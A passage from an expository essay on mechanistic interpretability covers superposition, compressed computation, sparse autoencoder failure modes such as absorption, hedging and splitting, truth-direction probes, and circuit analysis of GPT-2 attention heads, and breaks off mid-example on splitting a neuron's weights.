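A nonlinear decoder can recover the features from far fewer dimensions than a linear one. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, require only about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions for $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once. The decoder has to search for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that would produce the observed vector, which a single neuron can't do. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which the activation vector is a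 weighted sum of directions, from linear access, in which a projection recovers each value. A network might represent a feature linearly but need several more layers of computation to recover it. A linear probe could then fail to find a feature that the network stores and uses.

The quadratic requirement comes from insisting on every combination, including the unluckiest. Vompa considers one fixed combination and random directions. Positive and negative overlaps then tend to cancel out, so the number of dimensions has to grow only in proportion to $k$. Without other noise, the following is enough to keep every error below $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$:

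$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The next table applies both formulas to a layer that stores a million features, with an allowed error of 0.5.

| Active features | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for a fixed combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 1,500 |
| 100 | about 2.2 million | about 15,000 |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for readouts that only have to identify which features are present. With $d$ dimensions and suitable directions, thresholds can work for nearly all random combinations of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features, but they can work for every combination only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ features. In one of their examples, there are 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every pair has an overlap of magnitude exactly 1/7. Their theorem guarantees correct readings for any three features, but they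 also show an input with six features that the readout identifies correctly.

It is unclear how well these guarantees fit real language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or part of a word). If we treat the entries as the model's features and take 300 to be active, Vompa's formula gives about 54,000 dimensions, whereas typical language models have thousands. Fewer dimensions may still be enough for the model to read its features correctly, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not necessarily the minimum, and weakly active features interfere less than it allows for. But random directions and full-strength features probably describe such a model poorly, and training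 may have arranged the directions to suit the combinations of features that actually occur.

### Shared neurons, separate directions

Features in superposition share neurons, but each may still have its own direction, so the common description of them as sharing one representation can mislead. Suppose the two axes of the pentagon's plane are neurons and feature 1 lies along the first axis. The other four features each involve both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic, but each of the five features still has its own direction.

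So, as before, whether features 2 to 5 share a minimal realiser within the layer depends on whether we count neurons or directions as the layer's parts. The claim that one component realises several features in this network may be true if components are neurons but false if they are directions.

Overlapping directions are odd parts, however, because removing one changes the others. Suppose a researcher ablates direction 2 in the pentagon by subtracting the activation vector's projection onto it. If only feature 4 is present, its reading falls from 1 to 0.35, and feature 3's reading rises from 0.31 to 0.56, so feature 3 now wrongly reads as on. If features 1 and 3 are present, the ablation removes the whole activation vector, because their sum lies along direction 2. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that direction 2 represents features 1 and 3.

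A feature can also have two directions, one along which the network writes it and another along which it reads it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. A later neuron with weights (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0.6, 0.8). Weights of (0, 1.25) do the same for "happy". The vector for reading each feature must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors for writing the others. In an extreme construction, Garg and colleagues write all the features in almost the same direction and still read each one accurately, but this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the allowed error is small, the directions for reading and writing a feature nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular.

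*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the directions are more than a convenient way for researchers to divide up the activations, because no other set of the same size or smaller would do as well. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, that these sums are decodable, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. Then any other dictionary of $M$ directions that also never needs more than $K$ at once contains the same directions in a different order. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ directions for some inputs.

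Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree by itself, they would then need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which saves nothing over having separate words for each. The same reasoning explains why "cat" and "car" might be better candidates for features than a mixture of the two, without relying on which concepts people find natural. However, the theorem doesn't show that real networks meet its conditions.

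### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between them must be in superposition too. In their simplest example, a network uses a single weight of 2 to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension.

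Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of its input features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but the network had 100 features and only 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were frequently active, and many features when they were very rarely active.

In a smaller version, the researchers traced how the sharing worked. One neuron might take in feature 1 with a weight of 2 and feature 2 with a weight of −1/2, then pass its activation on to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 has a value of 1 and feature 2 has a value of 0, the neuron's activation is 2. This adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, but also adds 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron then strongly inhibits the second output, and the final ReLU turns the negative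 result into 0. The shared neuron therefore produces the right outputs only in combination with the second neuron, and a researcher who studied it alone would misjudge its effects.

To develop a theory of how far such sharing can go, Hänni and colleagues studied the "universal AND" problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). Each input is either on or off, and for every pair of inputs, it must be possible to read from the network whether both are on. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that a small layer can't give each pair its own neurons, but it can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations if few inputs are on at once.

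In Hänni and colleagues' proposed solution, each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are on. The reading for "cat and car" is the average activation of all the neurons that have both cat and car as inputs. If only cat and car are on, each of these neurons has an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If cat and dog are on instead, only those that also have dog as an input are active. If each neuron takes in one input in twenty, the false reading for "cat and car" is about 0.05. Each pair is read from many neurons, which also serve other pairs.

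If at most a fixed number of inputs are on at once, the number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. Both results are about very large networks. Shi and colleagues note that the power in the first result is eight, and that $(\log_2 n)^8$ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

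Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, established the first lower limits on the size of a network that computes in superposition. They considered networks that can output a given set of $m$ pairwise ANDs in any order, depending on the weights. There are $m!$ possible orders, so the weights need about $m \log m$ bits to specify one. A layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs has $d^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, $m$ can't grow faster than $d^2/\log d$, although the same layer could store a number of features that grows exponentially with $d$. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit and keeps both its inputs and outputs in superposition.

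The lower limit applies to networks that must be able to learn arbitrary connections between features. It is therefore consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose network computes more ANDs than the limit would allow. Their network has to compute only one fixed set of outputs, so its weights don't need to record a choice among different lists. A particular, highly regular function can require a much smaller network.

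Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network without the mixing. It again handled only half the features when trained on the usual squared error, but it handled all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily.

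In that last network, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that combinations of neurons, rather than individual neurons, determined which feature the network computed. However, the outputs were somewhat too small, and because the task was artificial, the result doesn't show how common such solutions are in language models.

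A readable feature may also be unrelated to what training selected. Shi and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND readable, as long as one uses the weights to choose the readout. One could therefore read "cat and car" from a layer never trained to detect that combination, even if no later layer used it.

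## Whether a single direction can carry two features

Because so many neurons respond to unrelated things, many researchers hoped that directions would match features one to one instead. This hope is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the hypothesis has historically combined the claim that language models represent everything along one-dimensional lines with the claim that each state of a model is a simple sum of a few of these representations.

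The hypothesis that each feature has its own line is false if taken literally, since two features can share a line by pointing in opposite directions, as in the toy models of superposition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) formulate the hypothesis with a ray, or half of a line, for each feature. This version is more plausible because two opposite features then have separate rays. A counterexample to it would be a ray that carries two features, or a feature that needs more than one ray.

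### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually look for these rays with sparse autoencoders. The version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet starts by encoding. For each entry $i$ in the dictionary, it projects the activation vector $h$ onto a reading vector $e_i$, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

It then decodes, which means that it tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up the entries' directions $D_i$ in these amounts, plus a constant vector $c$:

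$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i z_i D_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|D_i\|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the length of $D_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to match. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

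Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes, each of which accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One entry responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionaries only on text. This is unlikely to be an accident. But about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the loss only rewards accurate descriptions with small coefficients, without referring to features.

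High interpretability scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### "Short" and "starts with S"

A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty can favour merging two features that usually occur together. Suppose a model has one feature for the word "short" and another for words that start with S. The word "short" activates both features, while many other words activate only the second. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such cases the penalty discourages the autoencoder from learning a separate entry that matches each feature exactly.

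Suppose the two features have directions $\phi_S$ and $\phi_{\text{short}}$, at right angles and of length 1. Consider a family of dictionaries that differ in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = \phi_S - \delta\phi_{\text{short}}, \quad D_1 = \phi_S, \qquad e_2 = \phi_{\text{short}}, \quad D_2 = \phi_{\text{short}} + \delta\phi_S$$

With $\delta = 0$, each entry matches one feature. With $\delta = 1$, entry 1 is silent on "short", and entry 2 supplies both directions by itself. For the word "short", the coefficients are $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

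$$(1-\delta)\phi_S + \phi_{\text{short}} + \delta\phi_S = \phi_S + \phi_{\text{short}}$$

This is exactly right whatever $\delta$ is, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer the clean dictionary. If both features are present with probability $p_{\text{both}}$ and "starts with S" is present alone with probability $p_{\text{alone}}$, the average sum of the coefficients is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{alone}}$$

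The sum is lowest at $\delta = 1$. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Templeton and colleagues weight each coefficient by the length of its direction. With that weighting, the penalty still falls, but only to about 0.27.

Chanin and colleagues found what they call feature absorption in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One entry responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which had a separate entry. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main entry's cosine. But the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on whether the model named S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part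 from the entry, ablating it had no significant effect.

So the direction of one dictionary entry carries two features, and "starts with S" is spread over several entries. The merging is in the dictionary, and the network doesn't necessarily store the features this way. The linear probe found a single direction that identified words beginning with S, including words that the main entry missed. In the proof, the merging happens even though the true features are at right angles. Someone who used an entry to watch for deception, for example, could miss cases that a more specific entry had absorbed.

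Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Absorption can also occur when one feature doesn't strictly imply the other. In a toy model, the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time. When both were present, the coefficient for the broader feature was 0.67 instead of its true value of 1.

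### Dictionaries that are too small

A dictionary can also mix features because it has too few entries. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *feature hedging*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a single entry on activations that contained two features at right angles. Feature 1 was present 25% of the time, and feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the entry would represent only feature 1, but it contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

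Squared error explains this number well. The calculation here assumes that the entry reads and writes along the same direction, and ignores the constants and the penalty. An entry that points exactly along feature 1 leaves an average error of 0.05, because it misses feature 2 in 5% of inputs. The best direction is $\phi_1 + 0.24\,\phi_2$, up to its length, which leaves an error of about 0.038. This direction adds a small error whenever feature 1 occurs alone, but on average that is outweighed by the smaller error when both occur. If feature 2 is less likely when feature 1 is present, the entry contains a negative amount of feature 2.

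Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so *Feature Hedging* tests for hedging indirectly. The researchers added 64 entries to existing dictionaries and continued training. If the old entries had contained parts of the features that the new entries came to represent, training should have removed those parts, shifting the old directions along the new ones. The shift was larger than expected from random directions at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 entries. In one case, a new entry came to respond to links to style sheets in the code of web pages. The old entry that moved most along its direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use.

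Here too, a direction in the dictionary carries parts of two features that have separate directions in the network, at least in the toy model. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so one can't avoid both just by choosing the right size. (A full-sized dictionary did recover features that were only weakly correlated, so correlation by itself isn't fatal.)

### Splitting, and the search for atomic units

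Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early example in which a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Similarly, *A is for Absorption* describes a dictionary with separate entries for words that begin with a lower-case L and words that begin with a capital L.

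*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad entry by narrower ones that barely overlap and are together active on nearly the same inputs as the broad one. By this definition, the two entries for L could be one feature that occupies two directions or two features with a direction each, since both descriptions fit the same activations. Splitting is therefore evidence that dictionaries provide no fixed unit for counting features, not that a direction carries two features.

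Leask and colleagues tested this more systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added entries from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 to smaller ones. A dictionary of 1,536 entries had 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether.

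Researchers tested whether the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could be broken into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of its 49,152 entries. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

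This is the best candidate so far for a direction that carries several features, but it isn't conclusive. The decomposition accounts for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The answer depends on whether later layers use the parts. If a later neuron detects scientists by projecting onto the "scientist" part, a mention of Einstein will activate it, and the Einstein direction carries both features for that neuron. If no later neuron does this, the decomposition may reflect only which words appear in similar contexts.

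Leask and colleagues also give a simple example of why dictionaries combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries needs two of them to represent a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and needs only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary's directions are unique under certain conditions, but only among dictionaries with no more entries than it has, so their theorem doesn't rule out the one with nine.

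The activation vector for a blue square is the same whether we describe it as two features, "blue" and "square", or as a single conjunctive feature, "blue square". Which of these it realises can't depend on which dictionary a researcher happened to train.

### Days of the week

Other features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation divides it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, if the latitude and longitude of a place are independent, "location" is two features. If no rotation does this, the feature is irreducible.

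"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searches for irreducible features by grouping dictionary entries with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and other groups did the same with the months and with the years of the twentieth century.

A single direction is a poor way to read days of the week arranged in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, with Monday at 0 degrees. Projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the projection measures closeness to Monday but doesn't distinguish those two days. A direction at another angle could give all seven days different values, but some would be much closer together than others.

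Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and replaced the part of the activation that encoded Monday's position on the circle with that of another day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. On this evidence, the day of the week is one feature that occupies a plane rather than a single direction.

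Two papers from 2026 complicate this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The circle was present at the word for the starting month, but not at the later position and layer where the model did the addition. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, since changing the starting day changes the answer by either method. But the circle may be a way of storing the day rather than a variable the model calculates with.

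*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the space between the days is mostly empty. Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the weekday circle at a constant speed. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, which suggests seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar ones. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predictions of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed them by one to two hours.

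The question is still open, because Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes in the output when they steered between days. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened close to the output, where later layers have little chance to amplify or suppress a difference. If Gupta and colleagues are right about the earlier layers, the weekday plane looks less like one continuous feature and more like the pentagon in the toy models of superposition, with seven features that share two dimensions because they are rarely active together. One could still call it a single feature with seven values, since the geometry is the same either way. Colours or temperatures might be better candidates for features that fill a curve, since they vary continuously.

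Sparse autoencoders rarely show such structures whole. According to Bhalla and colleagues, two dictionary entries are enough to describe a plane, but a larger dictionary may cover a curve with many entries, each active on a short stretch of it. In practice, they found an untidy mixture of the two. One feature is therefore spread over several directions. This might explain why steering with a single entry is often unreliable, since it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

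### The "truth" direction

Engels and colleagues list the truth of statements among the properties for which researchers have found one-dimensional representations. Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". It is hard to tell whether the direction represents truth or something that is usually correlated with truth.

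Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two such methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). With the first, probes trained on ordinary statements generalised poorly to the same kinds of statement with "not" added. The second needs no labels and looks for a direction that separates a statement from its negation, since only one of them can be true. Levinstein and Herrmann object that other properties pass this test too. If most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so the method could just as easily find "commonly believed". Distinguishing this from truth requires statements on which the two differ, such as "bats are blind", which is commonly believed but false.

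Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation of the failure with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. In a simplified version of their model, let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

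$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

The general truth direction, $t_G$, works for both kinds of statement. The other direction, $t_P$, reverses when the statement contains a negation.

Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1.5)$. True affirmative statements are at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5), so a probe trained only on these will probably find the direction of (1, 1.5). A true negated statement is at (1, −1.5). Its dot product with (1, 1.5) is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe classifies it as false. If $t_P$ were (0, 0.5), a probe along (1, 0.5) would classify a true negated statement correctly, but with a score of 0.75 compared with 1.25 for a true affirmative statement.

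For simple negations, the product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true with the "not" removed. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its $\tau p$ is 1 because "Paris is in France" is true. The network therefore seems to represent both whether the whole statement is true and whether the claim inside it is true. These two features always match on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those finds one direction that mixes them.

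Later results are mixed. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), found that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have clearer ones, particularly for negation. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logically more complex ones and on question answering. But Haller and colleagues reported in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) that the separation between true and false statements breaks down as their wording becomes less like the model's training text. A direction that depends on familiar wording may track truth only within a limited range, or may track something closer to familiarity.

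### Features that never come apart

Negated statements separate the two truth features, but some features might coincide on every input a researcher has. No dictionary trained on the activations could then tell them apart. Suppose that features 1 and 2 always have the same value, $f$. Their contribution to the activation vector is

$$f\phi_1 + f\phi_2 = f(\phi_1 + \phi_2)$$

For any vector $v$, the directions $\phi_1 + v$ and $\phi_2 - v$ have the same sum as $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, so they produce the same activations. A training method that has access only to the activations can't distinguish between these pairs. A sparse autoencoder would normally have one entry along the sum because, by the formula for absorption, merging the two entries cuts the sum of their coefficients in half if feature 1 never occurs alone. Labels don't help a linear probe separate the features either, because both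 features have the same labels.

The argument requires the two features to occur together and in a fixed proportion. If a picture could contain a lot of one and a little of the other, the activations would spread over a plane, and a dictionary might be able to separate the features.

One reply is that later layers may treat the two features differently, even if no ordinary input reveals this. In the earlier example, where all fire engines are red and nothing else is, a picture of a fire engine might give the activation vector (1, 1). In network A, the subcircuit that identifies the colour reads the first number and the subcircuit that identifies the vehicle reads the second. In network B, both subcircuits read the average of the two numbers. On every picture in the data, both subcircuits in both networks read 1. If a researcher changes the activation to (1, 0), the colour subcircuit in network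 A still reads 1 and the vehicle subcircuit reads 0, while both subcircuits in network B read 0.5. Network A therefore has a separate direction for each feature, but no dictionary trained on its activations would find these two directions.

An unusual input might also separate the two features. If a picture of a green fire engine gives (0, 1) in network A, the network can represent the vehicle without the colour. This is more natural than an intervention, but it isn't always possible. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, so no picture of a triangle could separate the two properties.

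Both replies depend on how the network behaves outside the conditions in which it was trained. The vector (1, 0) may never occur naturally, and Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was unusually sensitive to small changes in the regions between the days, where activations from ordinary text seldom fall. A difference that appears only under such conditions could be a side effect of the weights that training left uncorrected because it did not affect the loss. Someone who thinks that content depends on what training selected could accept that network A has two readouts and still deny that it ever had two features.

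Network B is a better candidate for a direction that carries two features. Its two subcircuits read the same variable in this layer, so no intervention on the layer and no picture, however unusual, can make them read different values.

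## Subcircuits and weights that serve several tasks

In network B from the fire-engine example, the subcircuits for colour and vehicle read the same number but use it differently. To decide what such a number realises, we need to know how the network uses it. Researchers usually study this by choosing a task and looking for the subcircuit, or circuit, that performs it.

A mechanism can also be described as a finite automaton. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s that sorted the internal states of recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, into the states of such an automaton. This is close to Putnam's original idea of realisation, but it reveals little about shared parts because the network is in only one of these states at a time. With circuits, researchers can compare two tasks and see which parts of the network both use.

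### How researchers find and test a circuit

In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Their circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head assigns a weight, called attention, to that position and each earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from them to the residual stream.

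To find the relevant heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They copied one head's activation from the second run into the first, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, such as the output. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the head directly affected the target. They then used the heads they found as the next targets, working backwards through the model.

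The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to reduce how much "name mover" heads attend to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by knocking out heads, which means replacing their activations with averages. Let $F(X)$ be how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, on average, when only the heads in $X$ work normally. If $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit, the three tests are:

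- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** for every set $K$ of heads in $C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small, so the circuit and the model still match after the same knockouts.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some set $K$ of other heads in $C$ such that removing $v$ makes a large difference once $K$ is gone.

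The circuit scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. It seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the scores of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. The circuit is therefore missing something that the model can use. Every head passed the minimality test, though some made a difference of only about 1% of the model's score.

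The 26 heads are sufficient for the task only when other parts of the model are working too. Wang and colleagues left the model's MLPs (its layers of ordinary neurons) working throughout, and the model couldn't do the task when all the MLPs except the first were knocked out. The heads are therefore closer to a core realiser than to a total one.

### Minimality and backup heads

This minimality test is weaker than the definition of a minimal realiser, which has no proper part that would do the same job. In the smoke-detecting network where neuron 2 is a copy of neuron 1, a circuit containing both neurons passes the test, because each makes a difference once the other is removed. But either neuron alone would start the siren, so the circuit contains two minimal realisers and isn't one itself. The test checks whether every part is relevant, so it is closer to Fine's exact verification.

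The circuit in GPT-2 isn't a minimal realiser either. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out, among others, two "negative" heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. The smaller circuit's score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the full circuit's. So a set of heads can pass a sufficiency test that a larger set containing it fails. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one was more obviously incomplete.

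The circuit is incomplete mainly because of a group of "backup" heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to such losses.

Backup heads are a harder case than the copied smoke neuron, which is active whenever the original is. A realiser is a state of a component, and a backup head's state may change when the name movers stop working. So on an ordinary run, a set of backup heads may be able to realise the behaviour without being in the state that would realise it. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified, four already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so they may have been ordinary duplicates, but one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong name.

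### Shared heads in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared this circuit with the one for a different task, in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. The researchers found the circuits for both tasks in the larger GPT-2 Medium and took the most important 2% of heads in each. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both.

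In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy an answer from earlier in the text. The tasks differ mainly in the step between these two. In the task with names, "inhibition" heads direct the mover heads away from the wrong name, while in the task with colours, other heads direct them towards the right object. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help.

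GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the negative head raised accuracy to 78.1%, and changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make their changes to the heads. The negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so its effect was predictable. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. After the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as one would expect if the inhibition and mover heads were connected in the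 same way in both tasks.

### One function in two tasks, or two functions in one part

A mover head serves both tasks but may have only one function. We can describe it without mentioning either task, as a head that copies whatever it attends to, and this description predicts its effects in both. Similarly, the neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way has two kinds of stimulus but a single feature.

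Induction heads are a less clear case. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends to the "B" and usually makes the model more likely to repeat it. In the circuit for names, the heads attend in the same way, but later heads use their output to locate the first "John". This may be one function with two uses if a part's function is what it computes from its inputs, but there are two functions if a part's function depends on what later parts do with its output.

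More recent studies also find reuse, mostly of the first kind, in which one function serves several tasks. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2, uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic version of a task were partly reused on a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, however, so the shared heads may just help to produce such answers.

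Overlap between circuits can also mislead, because circuits with different connections may use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for continuing a repeated sequence, but some were extracted using sequences of common words and others using sequences of rare words. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

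Even repeated runs on words of the same frequency produced different circuits. The method could detect real differences, because it did so in small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two separate rules. Different circuits therefore don't imply different mechanisms. The reverse inference is risky too, since two tasks could use the same heads but different connections between them, or different features within the same head. (Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences within a component.)

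### Splitting the weights

If one part does have two functions, it may be possible to divide its weights between them. Suppose that a neuron detects cats along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and cars along (0.8, −0.6). Its weights are the sum:

$$(1.4,\; 0.2) = (0.6,\; 0.8) + (0.8,\; -0.6)$$

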